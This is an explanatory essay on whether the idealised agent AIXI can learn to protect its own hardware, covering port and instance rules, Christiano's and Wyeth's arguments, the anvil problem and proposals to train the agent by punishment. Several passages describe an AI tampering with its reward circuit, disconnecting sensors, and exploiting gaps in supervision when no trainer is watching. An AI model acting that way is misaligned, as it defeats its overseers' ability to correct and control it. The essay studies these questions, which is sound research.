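This answers lmm's objection, at least for an agent that seeks reward. To protect a building in New York, AIXI only needs to expect more reward with the building than without it, which doesn't require a concept of self. As itaibn0 points out, an agent that would be no worse off without the building would have no reason to protect it, even if it fully understood its place in the world.

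The example depends on the machines sharing data. If someone cuts the cable between two machines, the machines receive different percepts and soon compute different actions. Itaibn0 says it is then unclear whether the agent can learn to behave sensibly, and leaves this case out. An instance rule would need a condition to cover it, for example that a machine counts as an instance only while it receives the same percepts as the agent. Without such a condition, the rule would assign the same action to the outputs of machines that were computing different ones.

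Copies also affect which rule is shorter. A port rule can include several machines by listing their ports, but each new port takes more bits. Suppose, for illustration, that an instance rule is 20 bits longer than a rule for a single port, and that each additional port adds 8 bits. With two additional machines, the port rule grows by 16 bits and is still shorter than the instance rule. With three, it grows by 24 bits and is longer. The port rule also needs another entry whenever someone builds another machine, while the instance rule already predicts that the new machine will carry out the agent's actions.

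### How many observations it takes

This invented example shows how watching a copy can change AIXI's decision about its own machine. AIXI runs on one machine, and engineers have built a copy that receives the same percepts. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, left and right, and then sees on camera which one the copy performs. AIXI considers only two hypotheses. One has a port rule for the original machine, and the other has an instance rule that covers both machines and takes 20 more bits to specify. The prior odds therefore favour the port rule by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one.

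Under the instance rule, the copy performs the selected action with probability 1. Under the port rule, the copy is just another object in the room, and the example assumes that the hypothesis can't predict its choices better than a coin flip. It gives each match a probability of 1/2. The agent's own choice is not evidence for either hypothesis, but the image of the copy that follows it is. Every match doubles the odds in favour of the instance rule:

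```
odds of the instance rule against the port rule after n matches = 2^−20 · (1 ÷ 1/2)^n = 2^(n − 20)
```

The odds are even after 20 matches. But AIXI doesn't have to consider the instance rule likely before it protects its machine, because it could lose much more than it could gain by leaving the machine unprotected.

Suppose the engineers take the copy away, which leaves the original as the only machine still running. The agent can now destroy the original's processor. Under the port rule, this would save power and gain a reward of g = 1. Under the instance rule, it would forfeit V = 100, the net reward the agent could still earn by acting. With p for the probability of the instance rule, destroying the processor has the higher expected reward if

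```
(1 − p) · g > p · V,   which is the same as   p < g / (V + g) = 1/101
```

| Matches seen | Odds, port rule to instance rule | Probability of the instance rule | Expected change in reward from destroying the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about 1 in a million | +1.00 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1/1,025 | +0.90 |
| 13 | 128 to 1 | 1/129 | +0.22 |
| 14 | 64 to 1 | 1/65 | −0.55 |
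| 20 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 | −49.50 |

The agent destroys the processor if it has to decide after 13 matches and spares it after 14. At that point it still considers the port rule 64 times as likely as the instance rule.

The number of matches needed changes linearly with the difference in length, but only logarithmically with the stakes. If the instance rule were 40 bits longer instead of 20, the agent would need 34 matches. If V were a million instead of 100, one match would be enough. An agent with poor prospects needs more evidence. With g = 100 and V = 1, it would destroy the processor unless it had seen at least 27 matches.

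The table assumes that the agent must decide immediately, but AIXI's formula also includes the value of waiting. If the copy were still there and the agent could wait without penalty, it would do at least as well by watching more matches first. It might therefore spare the processor long before the 14th match.

The coin-flip assumption is probably too favourable to the instance rule. If the agent goes left every time, a port-rule program can predict the copy with a simple clause such as "this machine always goes left". A port-rule program that models the copy's circuits in enough detail might predict complicated choices as well. Both rules would then assign each match a probability close to 1, so a match would barely change the odds between them. Such a detailed program is possible in principle because the real copy can only run a computable approximation to AIXI, but the program would have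 to contain or derive a description of how the copy works. Watching a copy is therefore most informative when its choices are hard to predict from anything except the agent's own action.

### What data from before the damage cannot settle

A more serious problem with the example is that it gives AIXI only two hypotheses. Evidence that the copy performs the agent's selected actions therefore automatically counts as evidence that a broken machine would stop performing them, although these are separate claims. AIXI could also consider a broader port rule that writes the action at every output socket of the right type, whether or not the processor behind it works. Like the instance rule, this rule predicts that the copy will perform every selected action, but it may well be shorter because it leaves out the check for a working processor.

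Suppose the check adds 7 bits to the instance rule. The broader port rule then starts with 128 times the weight of the instance rule. Both rules give every match a probability of 1, so matches never change this ratio, and the probability of the instance rule can't rise above 1/129. This is below the threshold of 1/101, so the agent destroys its processor even after watching the copy obey a million times. If the check added only 6 bits, the probability could approach 1/65, and with enough matches the agent would spare the processor.

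If two hypotheses give identical probabilities to everything the agent perceives before the damage, Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same numbers, so the ratio between the weights stays at its prior value. This is true of a port rule under which the port keeps working after the last machine is lost and one under which it stops. The first percept that could distinguish them arrives after the machine is gone. If the port has stopped working by then, AIXI can no longer act on what it learns.

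An agent that keeps its machine intact never learns whether it was right about what would happen otherwise, just as AIXI never learned what the button it never pressed would do. Its expectations must therefore come from its prior and from indirect evidence.

#### Copies that break

An accident that crushes a copy's processor but leaves its sockets, motors and power supply intact would provide the most useful indirect evidence. The broader port rule predicts that the copy's arm will keep following the agent's actions, while the instance rule predicts that it will stop. If the arm stops, the broader port rule has failed, even though it had 128 times the instance rule's weight before the accident.

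One remaining rival is the hypothesis that every broken machine stops obeying except the last one. It also fits the data, but it requires both the check for a working processor and a clause that exempts one machine. If the clause adds 10 bits, the hypothesis has 1/1,024 of the weight of the instance rule. Before the accident, the prior favoured destroying the machine. It now favours protecting it, although the accident has not shown the agent what its own destruction would do.

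The accident is informative because the copy carried out the agent's own actions. Commenters on Bensinger's post discussed a different arrangement. Matheist asked whether two identical agents could recognise each other after watching themselves in mirrors. Cromulented objected that this would not teach AIXI about death, because a twin's destruction is just another input to the observer and doesn't end the observer's own percepts. Matheist then proposed a stronger version, in which several approximations to AIXI share a room with cameras, mirrors and cables for reading each other's percepts. When an anvil falls on one machine, the others read garbage from it. Matheist thinks they could infer that an anvil would do the same to them.

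Cromulented's objection does not affect the accident with the copy. In that case, AIXI only has to learn that a crushed machine no longer carries out AIXI's actions, and it can observe this while its percepts continue. But matheist's machines are separate agents, each with its own action tape. When one breaks, the others see the failure of a machine that never carried out their actions. They still need a reason to treat their own output bridge like their neighbour's, and sharing a room doesn't automatically give them one.

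#### Partial damage

An agent with only one machine can still learn from damage it survives. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes making many barely safe changes to AIXI's hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that its right arm slows down. If the change affects how the processor computes actions, the simplest port rule predicts no effect on the arm, so a visible effect is evidence against that rule. Engineers could tamper with the machine to produce such evidence, and a theorem describes how one variant of AIXI responds.

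Xia also suggests that AIXI could learn to protect its body by seeing that its actions achieve less when its motor is dead. Bensinger replies that AIXI might reason like people who believe in an immortal soul, who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but expect total brain damage to free it. AIXI might conclude that a damaged body hampers its actions and that it could lift heavier objects once the body was gone. Evidence from partial damage can't refute this hypothesis because the two are fully consistent.

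The hypothesis needs a rule for when damage stops being harmful and becomes liberating. A simple continuation of the trend, in which more damage means less control, needs no turning point. If the turning point takes many bits to describe, AIXI gives the hypothesis little weight. Bensinger's comparison shows that the belief is possible, but people's confidence in an afterlife is little evidence of how many bits AIXI would need to encode the hypothesis. The agent's decision depends on the size of this penalty, which is unknown.

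#### The fate of similar machines

AIXI will probably also see ordinary robots break, such as a factory robot whose arm stops when someone crushes its processor. Neither rule writes AIXI's actions into that robot, so both predict this from the normal laws of physics. The observation therefore doesn't change the odds between two complete hypotheses that contain the same physics.

It might still help through shared code. A program that predicts the behaviour of many robots may contain a routine for telling working processors from broken ones. An instance rule can reuse that routine, so its own check takes fewer bits. If the check takes 3 bits instead of 7, the broader port rule has 8 times the weight of the instance rule instead of 128 times. With enough matches from the copy, the probability of the instance rule can then approach 1/9, well above the threshold of 1/101.

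The size of this saving would depend on how the program models the world. A program that treats robots as machines with parts is likely to contain such a routine. One that simulates every particle predicts that the factory robot will stop without classifying its processor as broken, so an instance rule added to it would have to include the whole check.

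## Whether AIXI can conclude that physics computes its actions

Under both port rules and instance rules, the agent's actions affect the world. A physical theory that covers the agent's computer seems to need neither kind of rule, because the computer's circuits already determine what reaches the motors. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), Paul Christiano argues that an agent built like AIXI would come to favour such a theory, doubt that its actions change anything, and start behaving erratically.

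### Two models of an output wire

Christiano's agent is a computer that runs an approximation to AIXI inside an indestructible box. One wire carries percepts into the box and another carries actions out. He assumes that the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe have a short description, which the agent can work out. Given that description, a program needs another 10,000 bits to specify where the two wires are and when to read or set their voltages.

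He then compares two programs. The first, which can be called the *override model*, writes the agent's actions on the output wire and lets physics govern everything else, including the inside of the box. This is a port rule. The *physics-only model* ignores the action tape and lets physics govern the output wire too. Both read the percepts off the input wire. (Christiano calls the override model "Model 1" and the physics-only model "Model 2".)

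The models predict the same percepts for every action the agent takes, because the simulated circuits put the same signal on the wire as the override would. Their predictions differ for actions the agent didn't take. If the agent sent "left", the override model implies that sending "right" would have moved the arm right, while the physics-only model implies that the arm would still have moved left.

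The physics-only model is shorter because it has no code for the output wire. Christiano estimates that this makes it about 10,000 bits shorter, which would give it 2^10,000 times the weight of the override model. A commenter pointed out that both models must locate the input wire, and that the output wire might be easy to find from there. Christiano agreed that this makes the difference substantially smaller, but thought it would still be large enough for his argument. Even a 100-bit difference would give the physics-only model about 10^30 times the weight of the override model.

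### Why the behaviour might become erratic

An agent that gives nearly all its weight to the physics-only model could still behave sensibly, because that model predicts the same reward for every action and so doesn't affect the agent's choice. Christiano accepts this and considers whether the agent might therefore act as if it believed the override model. He doubts it, because many other programs also make predictions that depend on the agent's actions, and these programs are longer than the physics-only model but shorter than the override model.

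His deliberately silly example is a program that ignores the action tape unless the agent outputs the string 0011011000111010100, which makes the next percept include a large reward. Suppose this clause takes 60 bits and the output bridge takes 10,000. The program with the clause has 2^9,940 times the weight of the override model, so the agent outputs the string to see whether the reward arrives. When it doesn't, the agent tries another string.

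There are 524,288 strings of that length. An agent that makes ten binary choices a second could try them all in about 15 hours by overlapping them, but trying every 60-bit string would take more than three billion years. Christiano thinks other clauses would affect the agent's behaviour in more complicated ways, so he doesn't expect it to do exactly this. His point is that arbitrary clauses would govern what it does.

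One commenter replied that these clauses should cancel out, because for every program that adds reward after a string, another subtracts the same amount. But the cancellation would have to be almost perfect. If the penalty clause is one bit longer than the bonus clause, half of the bonus's weight is left over, and half of 2^9,940 is still an enormous advantage over the override model. Christiano's prediction of erratic behaviour is therefore plausible, provided the physics-only model outweighs the override model.

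### Wyeth's two replies

Cole Wyeth disputes both steps in a comment on Christiano's post. He first argues that AIXI's preference for short programs applies differently to percepts and actions. A program has to produce the percepts, but it reads the actions from the action tape and needs no code to generate them. As long as the agent sees its arm do what it chose, the tape fully explains the movement, and Wyeth considers this explanation simpler than any physical account of where the choice came from. He thinks Christiano's argument mainly applies if something can corrupt the agent's actions, or if AIXI is redefined to predict its actions as well as its percepts.

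Wyeth's second reply is that an agent in full control of its actions would ignore the possibility that the environment computes them, because that possibility should cancel out of the expected rewards. For the physics-only model itself, this is exactly right. If w is the model's weight and c is the total reward it predicts,

```
value of a plan = w · c + contribution of all the other hypotheses
```

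The first term is the same for every plan, including plans that begin by gathering information, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. The choice between destroying a processor and sparing it therefore depends on the relative weights of the port rule and the instance rule.

The second reply doesn't cover the programs with clauses about strings, because they predict different rewards for different actions. These programs matter only because each is a slightly longer version of the physics-only model and so has nearly as much weight. If the override model outweighs the physics-only model, it outweighs them too. Adding a similar clause to the override model makes that program longer and leaves it with a small fraction of the plain version's weight.

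Wyeth's case therefore depends on his first reply, which is incomplete. The physics-only model has to compute the actions itself. The override model is given the actions, but it needs extra code to specify where to write them. Which model gets more weight depends on how hard the actions are to compute.

### Counting the bits

AIXI doesn't test whether hypotheses predict its actions, but a program that ignores the action tape and gets an action wrong will usually get the consequences wrong too. Suppose the physics-only model assigns equal probability to the arm going left and going right, and the camera then shows it going right. The override model read "right" from the tape and gave this image twice the probability, so the physics-only model loses one bit relative to it. The physics-only model loses no bits on an action that has no visible effect.

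Let L be the length of the output bridge and D the total number of bits lost in this way so far. The physics-only model may also need C extra bits to describe the machine and its software, which the override model can leave out because it takes the actions from the tape. Then

```
weight of physics-only model ÷ weight of override model = 2^(L − C − D)
```

The physics-only model is ahead as long as C + D is less than L. In Christiano's universe, C is zero because the laws and the starting state already determine everything about the machine. But an agent that models only the room around it would have to add a description of the software. A one-megabyte program takes eight million bits before compression, so its physics-only model could start far behind.

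The table shows how long the override model would take to catch up if C is zero, L is 10,000 and the agent chooses between two actions whose effects it can always see.

| Probability that the physics-only model gives to each action the agent takes | Bits lost per action | Actions before the override model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | about 65,800 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | about 690,000 |
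| 0.999 | 0.00144 | about 6.9 million |
| 1 | 0 | never |

At ten actions a second, the first row takes less than 17 minutes and the fourth takes about eight days. The physics-only model keeps its lead only if its predictions are nearly perfect, or at least improve fast enough to keep the total loss below 10,000 bits.

Christiano is right if the agent is a deterministic, computable approximation to AIXI and the machine has a short description. Simulating the machine then produces every action exactly, including the agent's erratic experiments with strings, so D stays at zero. Wyeth is right if the software takes many bits to describe, or if the machine uses unpredictable electronic noise to choose between equally good actions. With such noise, 10,000 visible coin flips cancel the physics-only model's advantage.

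A commenter on Christiano's post described a case that seems to favour Wyeth. Suppose the agent's output wire leads to a repeater, which sends each action back as the first part of the next percept. "Copy the action tape" is a very short program, while a program that ignores the tape must derive a series of complicated actions. Christiano replied that a simulation of the physical universe already includes the agent, so it produces the actions on the wire without any additional code. This reply works if the agent's other percepts already require a complete simulation of the universe. If the repeater is the only source of percepts, a program that simulates a universe to predict them is needlessly long.

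### AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses

So far, the physics-only model has had the advantage that some program computes the agent's actions. But Leike and Hutter (2015) prove by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program computes the actions of exact AIXI.

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's action after every history. Someone could then use it to write an environment that gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some prior weight, say 1/1,000. AIXI always does what AIXI would do, so in this environment it always receives 0. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the average reward it expects falls towards 0 and eventually drops below 1/1,000.

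But the environment has predicted every percept perfectly, so its weight is still at least 1/1,000. It gives a reward of 1 at every step after a departure, so the expected reward from departing averages at least 1/1,000 per step. That is more than AIXI expects from its best action. Departing is one of the available actions, so this is a contradiction, and the supposed program can't exist.

No lower semicomputable environment in AIXI's hypothesis class can always display AIXI's next action on a screen. Wyeth and Hutter note in one of their proofs that a lower semicomputable environment is computable if it is deterministic and never stops producing percepts. An environment that always displayed AIXI's next action would therefore give a way to compute AIXI, which the previous proof rules out.

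Leike and Hutter also measure how far AIXI is from being computable. A function is *limit computable* if a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. Under the original definition with an unlimited lifetime, even agents that come close to AIXI's expected reward may not be limit computable for some universal machines. Under the repaired definition, which also counts rewards earned before the percepts break off, a limit-computable agent can come as close as desired to the best possible value. For some universal machines, however, no such agent is computable.

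No hypothesis can therefore contain a working copy of exact AIXI. This supports Wyeth, but less than it seems to, because the proof rules out a program that gives AIXI's action after *every* history, while the bit count depends only on the actions AIXI actually takes. For example, the simple rule "always L" predicts the agent that presses L until it dies. A physics-only model could replace the real machine with a dummy that follows this rule and lose no bits.

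In this case, erratic behaviour would correct itself. If the agent started to test strings, its arm would move in ways the dummy doesn't predict, and the physics-only model would fail or need a list of exceptions. Listing n unpredictable binary actions takes about n bits, so the list gives the model no advantage over guessing. Christiano's computable agent lacks this protection because a simulation of its machine also predicts the experiments.

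### Agents that cannot run a model of themselves

Any buildable version of AIXI would be a computable approximation, so some program would compute its actions. The agent might still be unable to run that program. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl itself takes on the order of t · 2^l steps per cycle, so simulating it exactly would far exceed the time limit on its hypotheses.

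Christiano recognised that this might save the agent from despair. A computer inside the universe can't simulate the whole universe, so it has time to check the physics-only model's signal on the output wire only occasionally. It can easily check the override model's signal, because it knows what it sent. Suppose it checks the physics-only model on one action in ten and treats the other nine as coin flips. The physics-only model then loses an average of 0.9 bits per action, and the override model catches up after about 11,100 actions.

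Christiano nevertheless expects the agent to favour the physics-only model, partly because a sensible reasoner would give some fixed probability to the model being exactly right, rather than treat every unchecked prediction as a separate guess. If that probability is 1/1,000, the model loses at most about 10 bits, however many predictions remain unchecked, and stays about 9,990 bits ahead. Christiano compares the agent's situation to his own, since he can't simulate himself but still believes that his behaviour results from physical law. An inference procedure might also use the fact that an algorithm produces the agent's outputs, if only to save computation.

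For agents that could be built, the dispute depends mainly on whether the agent can reason about a hypothesis without running it. An approximation of AIXI that scores hypotheses only by running them would tend to favour the override model, as Wyeth expects. One that can reason about a hypothesis without running it could reach the physics-only model, as people do. Christiano's argument is therefore more worrying for the second, more capable kind.

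#### Watching the circuits

Christiano adds that the agent may be able to observe its own hardware, for example through a camera that shows the signals inside the processor just before they reach the output wire. The override model changes only the wire, so it has to use ordinary physics to predict these signals. If it predicts them correctly, it has in effect already computed the action, and the override adds nothing. If it predicts them incorrectly, it loses the same bits as the physics-only model. In both cases, the physics-only model keeps its initial advantage.

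Christiano acknowledges that more complicated models might let the agent's actions affect the world in other ways. One such model writes the action at the earliest component the camera can see, and physics carries the signal from there to the wire. This model loses no bits on the visible signals because it takes them from the action tape. It needs its own output bridge, but the description of that bridge may be no longer than the original's. Watching part of the circuit could therefore move the output bridge deeper into the machine without removing it.

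If so, the agent would have reason to protect more of its hardware. Under a port rule that writes the action on the motor cable, the whole processor looks useless to the agent. If the rule instead writes the action at a visible component inside the processor, everything between that component and the motors carries the agent's actions, and only the parts before it would still look dispensable.

The physics-only model provides no such reason. Christiano notes that uncertainty between his two models doesn't help either. If the physics-only model is true, the agent has no control over what happens to its machine, so the override model determines what it does, and in that model the machine's computations are irrelevant.

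### Which parts of its machine AIXI can model

AIXI can't contain an exact model of its own decision-making, but most parts of a robot it controls don't make decisions. The comments on Nate Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a post about an agent that can't alter its own source code, include a long exchange about how much AIXI can learn about those parts.

One commenter argued that every hypothesis AIXI considers keeps the agent separate from the world. AIXI considers every computable model of the environment, but it uses one fixed model of its own operation and of the channel between itself and the environment. Another commenter replied that AIXI's hypothesis class contains programs that simulate a robot moving around and making choices arbitrarily close to AIXI's own. Since the real world contains such a robot, the second commenter expected these programs to gain weight as they made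 accurate predictions.

The commenter who raised the simulated robot also described an AIXI that has learned physics and sees itself in a mirror. Its hypotheses would be wrong about the component that performs Solomonoff induction, but it could model its camera and motors correctly because they follow computable physics. It could then tamper with its own inputs to maximise its reward. Soares agreed that AIXI would use electromagnetic radiation to flip bits on its input channel if this brought more reward. But he argued that although AIXItl might notice that its computer's memory matches the computations it performs, it wouldn't expect a change in the memory to change the results, and it "wouldn't pay a penny" to stop a cosmic ray from altering its code.

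The commenter came to agree after imagining a hypothesis in detail. The robot has a motherboard connected to sensors, motors and a sealed processor labelled "Solomonoff Magic". The hypothesis is a physics simulation that matches the real room, except that a computable approximation, including its waste heat, replaces the inside of the processor. In each cycle, the simulation runs from the action on the output wires to the percept on the input wires, then stops and waits for the next action. However accurate the physics is, the simulated signal never passes from the input wires through the processor to the output wires. The commenter identified this gap as the Cartesian boundary.

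The same commenter later became less sure, after considering another reading of Hutter's formula. On this reading, a hypothesis simulates the machine all the way from its input wire to its output wire, and AIXI discards any imagined future in which its action differs from the simulated output. A laser that cut the machine in half would then break the connection between percepts and actions inside the hypothesis. But the formula requires a program only to reproduce the percepts when it receives the actions, and never compares those actions with anything the program computes. Agents that assign probabilities to their own actions, such as the ones in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, do make that comparison.

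AIXI's hypotheses can represent more of the agent's hardware than the phrase "Cartesian boundary" suggests. A hypothesis can represent a scratched lens, a slow motor, a swapped pair of wires or a failing power supply, because each changes the percepts or the effects of the actions in a computable way. It can also include the processor as a physical object and, under an instance rule, make the agent's influence depend on whether the processor is intact. For exact AIXI, however, no hypothesis can derive the right action from the processor's workings after every history.

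Soares's claim about the memory is therefore too broad if it is meant to cover every program in the hypothesis class. A program in the class can model a flipped bit in a particular memory cell as changing which action reaches the motors. If AIXI gave that program enough weight, it would use resources to shield the cell. His claim more accurately describes the simplest port rule, which takes the action from the tape and ignores the memory.

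Side effects of the computation, such as heat, could also put the true environment outside AIXI's hypothesis class. If the heat from a machine running exact AIXI depended on every detail of its calculations, and the agent could measure that heat precisely, its percepts would depend on something no program can compute. The true environment might then match none of AIXI's hypotheses, in which case the usual guarantees about its predictions wouldn't apply. For a real computer, some program does compute the heat, but an exact simulation may take far more time than the agent has. The agent would then have to treat the fine variations as noise.

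## The objection that AIXI cannot foresee its own destruction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known objection to AIXI. He argued that neither AIXI nor its computable version, AIXItl, can model an outside event changing how it computes, so both would at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". Critics call this the *anvil problem*.

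The objection claims that AIXI can't model damage to its own computation and will therefore destroy itself. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first. Cole Wyeth wrote in a LessWrong comment that we can't assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but that this doesn't prove it would destroy itself. He said he had never seen a very rigorous argument for the anvil problem. Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove the failures that critics commonly assert, but they focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

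An invented example shows what the argument leaves out. AIXI has 100 steps left to live and earns a reward of 0.5 per step. Lifting the anvil costs 0.1. If every hypothesis predicts that life will go on as before once the anvil has landed, AIXI would pay 0.1 for nothing, so it leaves the anvil alone. Complete ignorance of death therefore isn't enough to make it drop the anvil. It has to expect an improvement. Let p be the probability it gives to the reward rising to 1 per step afterwards, and q the probability it gives to the reward falling to 0:

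```
expected change in reward from dropping the anvil = 50p − 50q − 0.1
```

AIXI drops the anvil only if p exceeds q by more than 0.002. If it could not represent any loss, q would be 0, and a slight chance of improvement would be enough. If it can represent a loss, its choice depends on how much weight it gives each possibility.

The phrase "just to see what happens" also overstates AIXI's curiosity, because AIXI values information only when it could lead to more reward later. Orseau's result on exploration showed that AIXI usually errs by stopping its experiments too early, so an AIXI that is already getting high reward might never touch the anvil.

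### Bensinger's case for naturalized induction

Rob Bensinger developed Yudkowsky's objection in a series of LessWrong posts that includes *The Problem with AIXI*. One of the earlier posts describes TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. It was programmed to treat "X fell" as "gravity moved X", as though gravity were a character. In one story, an ant fell into a river and its friend, a bird, rescued it. The program had gravity fall in too and drown, because gravity couldn't swim and had no friends to rescue it.

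Bensinger thinks AIXI separates its own thinking so strictly from the physical world that no hypothesis can connect them. This is the opposite of TALE-SPIN's mistake, which was failing to distinguish a law of nature from a living character. He calls the agent's Turing machine in Hutter's model Alice and the environment's Everett. In reality, besides sending Alice bits, Everett could write on her private work tape or crush her. People can easily imagine a pill that would erase their memories, but Alice can't consider one if she only ever considers which bit Everett will send next, however well she understands Everett.

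Bensinger calls the missing theory *naturalized induction*. Its hypotheses would describe lawful worlds that contain the agent as an ordinary part, and bridge hypotheses would connect that part to the agent's experiences. Some of these bridge hypotheses would allow the experiences to end. Even without a complete model of itself, an agent that knew its choices depended on a sensor, and its goals depended on those choices, would have a reason to protect the sensor. The same reasoning would apply to its memory, its motors and dangers its designers had never thought of. Bensinger admits that this is informal, and he offers no algorithm.

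He names three symptoms of AIXI's lack of such a theory:

- *Immortalism*: AIXI always expects more percepts, even after something has smashed its hardware.
- *Preference solipsism*: AIXI cares only about its own percepts, so once it understands its reward circuit, it will tamper with the circuit rather than do what its designers wanted.
- *Lack of self-improvement*: AIXI may understand its computer as a physical object without seeing that a better computer would make it think better.

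Preference solipsism has the least to do with bridging laws. It follows from defining the agent's goal as reward, and Bensinger accepts that tampering is not a mistake by AIXI's own standards. He also mentions a variant by Alex Mennen that has preferences about the modelled environment instead of its percepts. That variant is still Cartesian, so a designer can change what the agent wants without improving its understanding of its own machine.

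Bensinger thinks the fault is in AIXI itself, so better approximations wouldn't fix these problems. Extra computing power brings an approximation's choices closer to AIXI's, including the bad ones. He also thinks that AIXI's prior is unrealistic in a way that no amount of representative data would correct. This is his most contestable claim. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, he writes that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

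### Death as a dark screen and no reward

Much of the argument for immortalism concerns program length. Xia, a defender of AIXI invented by Bensinger, proposes adding programs that halt, or that print a special symbol for death and then nothing else. Bensinger replies that the halting instruction takes extra bits. Because AIXI has never experienced a halt, some shorter program will fit the same history and predict that the percepts continue.

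Xia points out that a learner who has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then a row of zeros, so Solomonoff induction can predict that something will run out. But Bensinger expects a robot's history to be a mix of good and bad experiences in which every run of zeros so far has ended, rather than a steady countdown. He compares the robot to a person who has had several implausible accidents with a toaster one morning, and who wouldn't conclude from them that the universe will cease to exist at the next attempt to make toast.

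Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts, and one of them saw no need for a halt. To the agent, the end of all observations is no different from receiving "black" or "nothing" at every later step, together with a fixed reward. The reward could be the worst possible or a neutral one. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable version of this, so in the specialist's view it can represent everything about death that matters to a decision. (AIXI's equations can also represent percepts that stop, through the probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned.)

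Bensinger had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a program that fits the history and then outputs null forever is always longer than one that fits the same history and then outputs garbage. Cyan, a commenter, asked why he was so convinced that the mistaken view of the world had the shorter program.

AIXI can probably foresee damage to its sensors. Suppose a program simulates the room and has an input bridge that reads the voltage on the camera cable. When a simulated anvil crushes the simulated camera, the simulated physics brings the voltage to zero, and the program outputs black images without any special rule for death. A program with the same physics and input bridge would need extra code to predict clear pictures from a crushed camera. AIXI can learn the relevant physics by breaking a spare camera.

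Reward works the same way. If the anvil also crushes the receiver for the reward signal, the input bridge reads a dead wire. The reward AIXI expects then depends on how the engineers encoded it. If zero volts means a reward of 0 and the agent normally earns 0.5, it has a good reason to keep anvils away from the receiver, but if zero volts means the highest reward, it has a good reason to cut the wire.

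AIXI can therefore predict the effects of an anvil flattening the robot's whole head, including its camera and reward receiver, more easily than those of an accident that crushes only the processor. Once it has learned ordinary physics, AIXI can expect the anvil to bring darkness and lost reward, even if it is entirely wrong about its processor. But if only the processor is crushed, AIXI under a port rule would still expect everything to carry on as before, and knowing the physics of cameras would not correct that expectation.

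### Punishing the agent as it approaches danger

Xia's main proposal is to leave AIXI's beliefs alone and train its behaviour. Hutter has suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a button to reward it for doing the right thing. That person could also reduce the reward slightly whenever AIXI starts to lift an anvil over its head or moves towards the rim of a volcano. AIXI would learn to avoid these situations without knowing that they are deadly.

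Bensinger agrees that this might work for some dangers. A trainer can keep AIXI off cliffs by punishing it for going near them. But if its job is to rescue mountain climbers, it has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal and no warning comes first. And if AIXI tampers with its memory, it may forget the punishment along with everything else. Xia proposes punishing AIXI before it starts tampering.

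Xia also thinks that training would extend to unfamiliar dangers, because Solomonoff induction is best at generalising. After meeting eight deadly things that hurt more as they came closer, AIXI should predict fairly well that a ninth will do the same. Bensinger replies that AIXI would be learning what its trainers consider deadly. If a threat is so exotic that the trainers would miss it, a good predictor will expect them to miss it and so expect no punishment. This is a strong objection to the button, because AIXI's skill at prediction lets it find the gaps in its trainers' knowledge.

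Supervision creates a similar gap. AIXI can notice that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment and suspect that the edge of the cliff is harmless when nobody is there. It tests this at the first opportunity and finds that it was right.

A pain sensor would avoid some of these difficulties. One commenter imagines heat sensors that lower the reward as the robot approaches a fire. AIXI would then expect the reward to keep falling closer to the flames, because a hypothesis that places a large reward inside the fire requires a longer program. The sensor also works when the trainer is absent. A child pulls its hand out of a flame without knowing what heat does to tissue, and AIXI could likewise avoid fire without a hypothesis about what fire does to its processor.

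However, the sensor detects only what its designers built it to detect, and a reward-seeking agent may prefer to disconnect it. Preference solipsism thus undermines the training that was meant to compensate for immortalism.

#### How large the punishment has to be

Bensinger also worries that small, temporary punishments might not deter AIXI from a gamble, such as jumping off the cliff in case there is a huge reward at the bottom. He suggests that the expected punishment may have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, in which case avoiding it might dominate everything AIXI does.

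A smaller punishment would probably deter AIXI. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, earns 0.6 per step and can earn at most 1. Jumping could then gain it at most 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If it gives this outcome a probability of 1/100 and otherwise expects its rewards to continue as before, its expected gain from jumping is 4. An expected punishment slightly above 4 would deter it, whereas Bensinger's suggestion implies 1,000. The trainer's main difficulty is that nobody can look up the probability AIXI gives to a reward at the bottom of the cliff.

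The specialist is more hopeful about training. Trainers can teach AIXI as adults teach children, by giving it very bad rewards when it tries something dangerous, and even by deceiving it. The specialist calls it a blessing that AIXI isn't guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in every environment, because a lesson might then hold indefinitely. AIXI also explores no more than is rational, unlike human teenagers. The specialist still expects control to be very hard in practice over long periods, and considers more exploratory versions of AIXI much worse. A pessimistic version might be easy to control and still very capable, although it would need some pushing to act at all.

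#### Training through false beliefs

Other patches in *The Problem with AIXI* change what AIXI believes about death. Xia suggests that AIXI might treat the end of its planning period as death, because it doesn't care about rewards after that point. But the programmer sets that point in advance, and an accident can destroy AIXI earlier. Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards follow a reliable sign of imminent death. Bensinger asks how anyone would specify those signs, since a webcam could show an enormous number of different images just before AIXI is destroyed.

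One proposed patch is to place AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body. It might conclude that it will return there if it loses the body, and so behave like an agent that fears death. Bensinger doubts that this false belief would leave AIXI's other beliefs unchanged. Programs that generate ordinary physics plus a hell may differ from ordinary physics in other ways, so AIXI might come to fear harmless things. Xia replies that AIXI would test those fears and discard them. Bensinger points out that this reply conflicts with the patch, which depends on AIXI being too afraid of the hell to test whether it would return there.

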